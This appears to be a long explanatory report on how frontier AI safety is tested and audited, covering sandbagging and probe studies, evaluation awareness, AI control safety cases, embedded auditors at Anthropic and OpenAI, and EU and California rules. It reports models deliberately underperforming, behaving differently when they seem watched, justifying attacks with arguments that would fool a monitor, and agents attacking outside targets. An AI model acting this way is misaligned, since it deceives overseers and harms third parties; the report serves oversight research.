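Three successes out of three are encouraging, but at 95% confidence the true success rate of such audits could be as low as 37%. At that rate, a flawed model would pass 63% of the time, and a clean audit would lower a 10% prior probability that a model is flawed only to 6.5%. Even this calculation treats the three teams as independent trials, although they all examined one model with one objective.

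Seth and Sankarapu cite the game as evidence for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Some of the successful teams used interpretability tools, but they also had the training data, which included documents describing the errors that the model exploited. If an objective emerged by accident, the training data might not contain such documents.

The investigators did worse in a later game at AISI on sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms, for example to hide a dangerous capability. One team trained several models, some of which sandbagged, and another tried to identify which ones did. Ten detection methods were evaluated in total, but the second team could not do so reliably. This weakens any safety argument that relies on a model's failure in a capability test.

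### Probes and test awareness in newer models

A probe reads a model's internal activations, so it may detect something that doesn't show in the model's answers. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study of reasoning models in which probes detected an internal tendency to refuse a request. That tendency dropped sharply during the reasoning, before the model began its answer, and someone reading only the answer could not have detected the drop.

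Probes have detected staged deception in the laboratory at least 95% of the time. If they detected hidden flaws at the same rate, a clean result would lower a 10% prior probability of a flaw to 0.6% or less. Nobody knows whether they would do as well with an objective that arose by accident.

Probes are also hard to use as alarms when deception is rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. In a million answers, it would raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The probe may still be useful for choosing which conversations to examine, if reviewers have time for about 10,000 of them.

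Some researchers try to reduce test awareness directly through a technique called steering. They compare a model's activations in conversations that look like tests with those in conversations that look like ordinary use, then shift the activations along the difference while the model runs. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that steering reduced the ability of open models to distinguish the two kinds of conversation. In one model with 8 billion parameters, steering also changed behaviour on three other tasks, while random shifts did not. The model's general accuracy fell only modestly.

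If steering worked equally well on frontier models, flawed models would pass less often, so a pass would be stronger evidence of safety. However, testers would need access to the model's internals, and they would be testing an altered version of the deployed model.

Some evaluators have concluded that their tests cannot currently settle the question. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often referred to being tested. This was sensible, since a clean result would hardly have changed the probability of a flaw.

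In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who appears to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to users who appeared to work for AI companies. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, as saying that older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they were adjusting to the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does.

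Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not think it is being watched. Steinhardt objected that sampling real use does not let anyone anticipate new problems. The objection is fair, but some problems appear only in real use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before using it widely inside the company. The most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, while staff were monitoring its work.

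Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept the model's bad arguments for its actions. In the July incident, Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad arguments that the targets were simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers routinely use such files. Anthropic says its own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the earlier incidents because it would have accepted this kind of argument.

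### How test results enter safety cases

Developers use these results as evidence in safety cases, which make four main kinds of argument:

| Argument | Main evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unable to cause the harm | Failures on dangerous tasks | Sandbagging, too little computing power, or easier targets elsewhere |
| Safeguards stop people from misusing it | Attacks on the safeguards by skilled testers | A new universal jailbreak |
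| Monitoring and restrictions would contain it if it misbehaved | Exercises in which testers make a model attack the controls | An attack that the testers did not think of |
| The model does not tend to misbehave | Conduct tests, audits and probes | Test awareness |

AISI published a template in 2024 for arguing that a model is unable to carry out cyberattacks, and an example of a safety case for misuse safeguards in 2025. After Zero Energy, nobody can credibly argue that the Astra models are unable to attack a network, so a safety case for their public release has to rely mainly on safeguards.

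The third argument, known as AI control, assumes that the model may have bad aims, as the proof about the hospital's database does, so it doesn't need to show that such aims are absent. Testers play the part of a model with bad aims and try to get past the safeguards, but they can only stand in for a model that is no better at this than they are.

Feakins and colleagues argue that these safety cases follow the form of an established method but omit much of its hazard analysis. In that method, safety engineers estimate how likely and how severe each hazard is, decide what risk is acceptable and work out how to control the hazard. The safety case then explains and justifies that work. Feakins and colleagues also criticise developers for writing their safety cases at the end of development.

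Feakins and colleagues criticise one example that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", without an argument connecting the two. That argument would have to explain why failure on certain tasks, with a certain amount of computing power, means that attackers could not succeed elsewhere. Feakins and colleagues also point out that developers justify using safety cases by their record in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. That record does not support safety cases that leave out the methods that produced it.

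The criticised frameworks already answer some of the objections. *Safety Cases*, the early framework from 2024, deliberately covers only deployment decisions and suggests that developers could adapt it to decisions about further training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that later work discusses development and lists open problems, but they consider its treatment of both too brief. AISI's researchers also call several of their documents "sketches" and "templates", so it would be unfair to judge them as finished safety cases. The frameworks can also be defended on practical grounds, because people who study loss of control over AI have only a few incidents to learn from, while aviation engineers can draw on decades of accident reports.

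A short accident history justifies an incomplete list of hazards, but evaluators still need a list before they start. AISI's own incident supports the engineers on this point. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A hazard analysis of the test would have required the institute to consider whom a persistent agent with internet access might harm. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its remit.

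## Outside auditors at frontier AI companies

A stress test can show what a model does in a laboratory, but not whether the developer ran the tests it describes, what its unreleased models are doing inside the company, or who decided to release a model despite a warning. To check claims about these things, outsiders need information that the company does not publish. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits in which outsiders use deep but secure access to verify a developer's safety and security claims. When they wrote in January 2026, they thought no full audit of this kind existed yet. Several companies have since let outside assessors into their offices.

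Such access can give auditors information that no test of a model could reveal, as an example from Anthropic shows. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models, read the confidential version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

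### What a test of the released model leaves out

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a model's final version shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. Some of the worst risks arise while staff use a model inside the company, where it might sabotage the training of its successor. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo cites a recent incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, where the problem arose long before there was a final version to test. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to do this testing inside companies, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

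An auditor can also draw the wrong conclusions about a company from correct findings about one of its models. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen. A developer's public chatbot may have strong safeguards while the company uses a version internally with fewer restrictions and wider permissions. A small change to a filter can make earlier test results out of date. If thieves copy a model's weights, they can run it without the safeguards the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Computing power that nobody can account for may indicate an undisclosed training run, and knowing what pressures the writers of a safety document faced helps an auditor judge how far to trust it.

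### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust:

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor still assumes | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Outputs and written reasoning of several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | The company's statements are true | Already done |
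| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals; samples of training data and logs; records of decisions and computing use; interviews across departments | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | All weights and training data; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
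| AAL-4, very high | All of this, with tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Nobody has a method of evasion that is unknown to the experts | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates are estimates from January 2026. For the top two levels, they assumed that large investments would begin soon.

Suppose a company claims that its staff never start using a new model until it has passed certain safety tests. In an AAL-1 audit, which takes weeks or a few months, the auditor would read the rule, question a few key people and run separate tests on one model. That could expose a glaring failure, but the auditor would have only the company's word about its other models. Brundage and colleagues judge one METR review of an Anthropic risk report to be among the first audits at this level. For a later review, METR read five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review,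 and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000.

An AAL-2 audit takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor would pick some past models, compare the dates of their safety tests with the logs of their first use, and repeat some of the tests. This can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but only in the areas the auditor samples. If a company has run 100 tests and misreported five, an auditor who repeats ten at random has a 42% chance of including at least one of the five. The auditor would have to repeat 45 to have a 95% chance. If the company chooses which tests are repeated, the chance may be zero.

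At AAL-3, the auditor would monitor every training run and launch in real time for several years, and could investigate anything. A company could then hardly hide a large training run without tampering with the monitoring. Even a willing company could not buy such an audit today, because the auditor would need cryptographic records showing how a model's weights were produced, software that detects undisclosed training, and a much better understanding of what happens inside models. AAL-3 also requires two things that are not yet in place: an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit, and a source of payment other than the company.

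At AAL-4, the auditors would assume that the company was skilled, well funded and trying to cheat them. Several teams with no shared tools or staff would check the same claims, inspect data centres without warning, and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as an agreement between the United States and China. The necessary hardware and software are still at the research stage.

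People who work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, and all three organizations would gain from demand for audits. The scale is still useful, because an auditor who states a level also has to state what they accepted without checking.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators access like that of its employees. Anthropic began doing so in October. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings without an Anthropic veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in certain categories of sensitive information and decides what falls into them.

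In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic writes that some information about safety could help malicious people and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. The company would therefore rather show this information to evaluators and have them publish their conclusions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

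METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models shows how this works in practice, although the work began in August, before the new arrangement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, although Brinsa says METR got more access than it had expected. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

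Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind this estimate. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

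METR's conclusion is fragile by Seth and Sankarapu's definition, because no other independent party can reproduce the check. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Officials who watched Cruise's crash video had no warning that anything was missing. Anthropic also let METR publish a headline figure that went slightly further than its own statement in August.

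The subject of the audit probably explains much of the redaction. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let METR study their most capable internal models for a pilot on the risks of misaligned AI agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence of what makes research faster is much more useful to a competitor than evidence that a company's agents can be monitored.

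### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. Each has its own subject:

- Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them.
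- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It may later assess OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce is spending six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is analysing them during training.

The questions are well chosen. Apollo, for example, will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Checking the first and third requires OpenAI's training data and internal logs.

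Transluce has published its terms in detail in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They are considerably tighter than METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Scope | METR chooses its methods; Anthropic can refuse requests | Agreed beforehand; OpenAI decides on any further requests |
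| Redaction | Anthropic can require it, in preset categories | OpenAI can request it for any non-public information |
| Publication | No veto | Nothing about internal-only models; OpenAI sees the report first |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | None, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |

The entries on METR's scope and payment describe its November assessment. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

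The rule about internal-only models removes much of the benefit of auditing from inside OpenAI. If Transluce finds that an unreleased model deceives its users, it cannot tell the public, but it can tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the full report and can hear disputes about access or redactions. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

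The other agreements divide control in different ways. OpenAI chose the training run that METR will examine, and METR sets its own priorities within it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks "a lot like" contract work. He welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it does not meet Altman's pledge.

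Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that only two of the four assessors seemed really able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

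### Whether staff can speak to assessors

Documents are of little use to an auditor who does not know which ones matter. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Von Arx likewise said that employees help assessors find their blind spots.

At OpenAI, Apollo may talk freely only to employees the company has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, though it can ask OpenAI to approve more people. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

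The attestation rule has some merit. An employee may be mistaken, and it is easier to hold a company to account for a false statement it signed than for an engineer's mistaken informal remark. But these rules make it hard for an employee to warn an assessor in confidence, perhaps about a manager.

Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the programme's conditions unacceptable. Companies need rules on confidential information, and an employee could break them while talking to an evaluator. But employees who are unsure which conversations are allowed have good reason to say less. A written list of what staff may tell evaluators, with protection for anyone who keeps to it, would help both sides.

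### The White House accord

Anthropic and OpenAI also made a commitment to the American government when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The companies agreed to monitor risks, put safety controls in place and have outsiders check that the controls work. They also agreed that an independent board committee would oversee the findings.

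The accord had no deadlines until December, when the six companies accepted those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a meeting of the board committee.

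All of this is voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, a month before its control standards are due. Those standards are internal, so the auditor may end up checking the company against its own rules. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own criteria.

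Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would benefit from a rule that only accredited firms qualify, but the accord does leave these points undefined. OpenAI presents its four pilots as fulfilling the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible, although one of the four mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers. METR once stated, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

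Even a binding audit rule may achieve little if its scope is narrow. In 2021 New York City passed a law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

### Payment by the audited company

Financial auditing is the best-known case of private auditors checking confidential information for the public, but auditors can lose a lot of income by upsetting a client. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal.

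*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. A random group of factories instead got auditors who were randomly assigned, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and checked with repeat measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, the effect cannot be attributed to payment alone. Frontier AI is a very different industry, but its companies also choose who assesses them.

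METR and Transluce avoid the most obvious conflict by taking no money from the companies they assess. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR still falls far short of an accountant's independence. METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which has a cash value. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR has only about 35 employees, and Anthropic could end their arrangement at any time.

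None of this shows that METR's findings are wrong, and its willingness to publish the ties and the redactions counts in its favour. But outsiders cannot see the evidence, so they have unusually good reason to care whether the people who saw it are independent. Gyges's last point also weakens Anthropic's comparison of METR to the resident examiners inside banks, because those examiners work for the government and a bank cannot ask them to leave.

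Auditors who work inside a company may form new ties with its staff. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor who directs a consultancy, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo, who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, worries about auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays and make friends. Some critics also want assessors to have more contact with staff, which is hard to reconcile with this concern. Accountants face the same problem, and American law addresses it partly by requiring the partner who leads an audit to hand over that role after five years.

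### Shopping for a lenient auditor

A company that chooses its auditor can choose a lenient one, or hire several and publish only the best result. The second method works even if every auditor is honest. If a system has a serious fault and each auditor has a 20% chance of missing it, a company that commissions five independent audits has a 67% chance of receiving at least one clean report. Announcing every audit before it starts would make a missing report noticeable. OpenAI has in effect done this for its four pilots. Brundage and colleagues also suggest standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people can move in either direction between an auditor and a company it has audited.

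Such rules need an enforcer. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can fine or bar them. Listed companies and brokers fund it through fees, and a government agency approves its standards. The law that created the board also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke accreditation. They also want research into ways of paying auditors that do not depend on the audited company. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

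The PCAOB's record suggests that inspection is necessary and difficult. Its staff estimated that in about 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower. Still, the auditors were experienced firms that knew an inspector might read their files.

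An inspector of AI auditors would have much less to judge an audit against than the PCAOB, which has detailed standards on what evidence an auditor needs. Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work, says that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Evaluators have begun by setting standards for the conditions they work under. Transluce will describe its access at OpenAI according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on the minimum conditions an evaluator needs. An inspector could use AEF-1 to check whether Transluce had enough access to do its job, but not whether its evidence was strong enough to support its conclusions.

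## What the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require as evidence

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to invite their outside assessors, but the law also requires some developers to produce evidence of safety. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats many AI systems as products, and their makers must show that the systems meet certain requirements before selling them. The Act also places duties on developers of general-purpose models. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies only to developers of the largest models and mainly requires them to publish how they handle catastrophic risk.

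### A CV sorter's route to market

Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, lists CV sorting among the high-risk uses, along with exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery. Once the rules for such systems apply, the company will have to:

1. Design the software to meet Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. These cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
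2. Write technical documentation that describes the design, the training data and the test results, and keep it for ten years.
3. Carry out a conformity assessment, the legal procedure for establishing that a product meets the requirements.
4. Sign a declaration of conformity, put the CE mark on the product and enter it in an EU database.
5. Monitor the software after sale and report serious incidents.

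The company does the conformity assessment itself. Makers of some other systems need a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has designated to assess products. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, notified bodies currently assess only one entry on the Act's list of high-risk uses, biometric systems such as face recognition. Even the makers of these systems can often do the assessment themselves if they follow official standards. High-risk AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's own procedure, which may involve a notified body.

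The first outside check on a CV sorter may therefore come after it is on sale. National market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and datasets, and the source code if those are not enough. They can also order the product off the market. These authorities coordinate through the European AI Board. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* that the board's September 2026 agenda included enforcement priorities, recent incidents and market surveillance.

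### Measuring "appropriate" accuracy

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" but sets no numerical threshold. The company chooses the metric and must state the resulting accuracy in the instructions for use.

The choice of measure matters because a less useful program can have higher accuracy. Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs and 500 of them are suitable. A program that rejects everyone is right about 9,500 people, so it is 95% accurate. A program that finds 400 of the suitable applicants but wrongly passes 600 others is only 93% accurate, though far more useful.

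Someone also has to decide who counts as suitable. An employer learns how well people work only if it hires them, so it never finds out which rejections were mistakes. The employer could use recruiters' past decisions instead, but it would then be measuring agreement with those recruiters, including any prejudices they had.

A checkable version of the requirement might be that the program passes at least 80% of the applicants whom two independent recruiters would both interview, with the rates for men and women no more than five percentage points apart. Estimating that difference to within five points at 95% confidence takes about 490 such men and 490 such women. If one applicant in 20 meets the recruiters' standard, the recruiters would have to read about 20,000 applications. A large vendor could run this test, but Article 15 doesn't require it or any other specific test.

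Human oversight is harder to measure. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to "correctly interpret" its output. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the Act doesn't specify how correct the interpretation must be or how to check it. On a permissive reading, a company whose system scores CVs could comply by highlighting the words that most affected each score, even if the highlighting misled people about how the system works.

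The company could learn more from an experiment in which it gave recruiters 100 applications that the program had scored wrongly and counted how many scores they overruled. If they overruled 30, the true rate would probably lie between 22% and 40%. Giving the highlighting to only half of the recruiters would show whether it helped. But Article 14 requires only that the design enable people to oversee the system, so the company could still blame a poor result on careless recruiters.

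One of the 2026 amendments is easier to test. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose and systems that lack adequate safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and "reproducible" result. A tester who finds a prompt that repeatedly produces such images has established part of the case, and anyone with access to the system can repeat the test. Whether the safeguards are adequate is still a matter of judgement.

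### One standard and two postponements

The EU expects technical standards to specify what words like "appropriate" mean. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The Commission's request for AI standards ties this presumption to Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act.

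The Commission asked for these standards in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard was available and the others were still in development.

That standard, EN 18286, gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers quality management, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it mainly to Article 17, which sets out how a provider must organise its work. In *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, CEN-CENELEC says it turns legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". An assessor could confirm that the CV company has a procedure for testing accuracy and follows it, without learning whether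 the program is accurate enough.

The people who write the remaining standards will largely decide what "appropriate" means. Much of this work takes place in committees that few outsiders follow. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 for more transparency about this work.

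The missing standards were one reason for the postponements in the 2026 amendments. The main dates are now:

| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of those already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added by the 2026 amendments |
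| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as CV sorting |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Even after those dates, older systems can stay on the market. If the CV sorter goes on sale in November 2027, the company can keep selling it without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Software companies usually update their products often, so this exemption may be short for many of them. The exemption also gives them a reason to describe an update as minor.

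Notified bodies already designated under product-safety laws may assess high-risk AI, on certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, leaving a gap of about six months before the rules for AI in those products apply. The bodies can apply for full designation under the AI Act at any time, and a new system of codes will record which kinds of AI each is competent to assess.

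Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and argues that they only gave the EU more time. The extra time is useful if the standards arrive, because companies can hardly prepare to meet standards that haven't been written. But the new dates are fixed, so if CEN and CENELEC miss another deadline, the CV company will have to decide for itself what "appropriate" means.

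### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

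Article 55 requires the evaluations to follow "standardised protocols". As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament. The Commission instead points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice. Following the Code helps a company show that it complies but does not create a presumption of conformity.

Signatories to the Code's safety and security chapter agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or they have searched for evaluators and found none. Both exceptions are reasonable, but the company is the first to judge whether they apply.

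Other parts of the Code concern how a company is run. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8, under which each developer must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. The developer must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". An outsider could check the assignments by reading a document and the resources by looking at budgets. Checking the culture would take something like an anonymous staff survey, and someone would still have to decide what result counted as healthy.

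The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers and can demand documents and information from them. If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an interface or to the source code. It can also require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

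Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office generally supervises a product as well as the model it is based on if the same corporate group develops both. The Office would therefore supervise a CV sorter that OpenAI built on its own model, while a national authority would supervise one that a small company built on the same model. The Office can make on-site inspections for the products it supervises. When a national authority asks the Office to act, the Office has four months to say whether it will.

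### What California kept from SB 1047

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A group of experts then recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), and SB 53 followed a few months later.

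| | EU rules for models with systemic risk | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check | The AI Office can evaluate a model | Yearly audit | None required |
| Shutdown | The AI Office can require withdrawal | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Deadline for incident reports | Without undue delay | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
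| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | For serious harm, 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

Most of SB 53's duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that one incident involving a model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new model, a developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

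Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The reports are confidential, but from 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary without names. The law protects employees who work on the risk of such incidents from retaliation when they warn the authorities and have good reason to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. This special protection does not cover an engineer in another department who notices the same danger. Large developers must also give the protected employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

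Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework can be fined. But *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law provides no systematic way to detect violations. ARI expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of SB 53 after its first year. They argue that regulating early may lock in bad policies, while waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence, which can help the state learn what stricter rules should contain. The report comes from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. Some contributors have since moved to Anthropic and to the Office of Emergency Services, which gives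 them a stake in the law.

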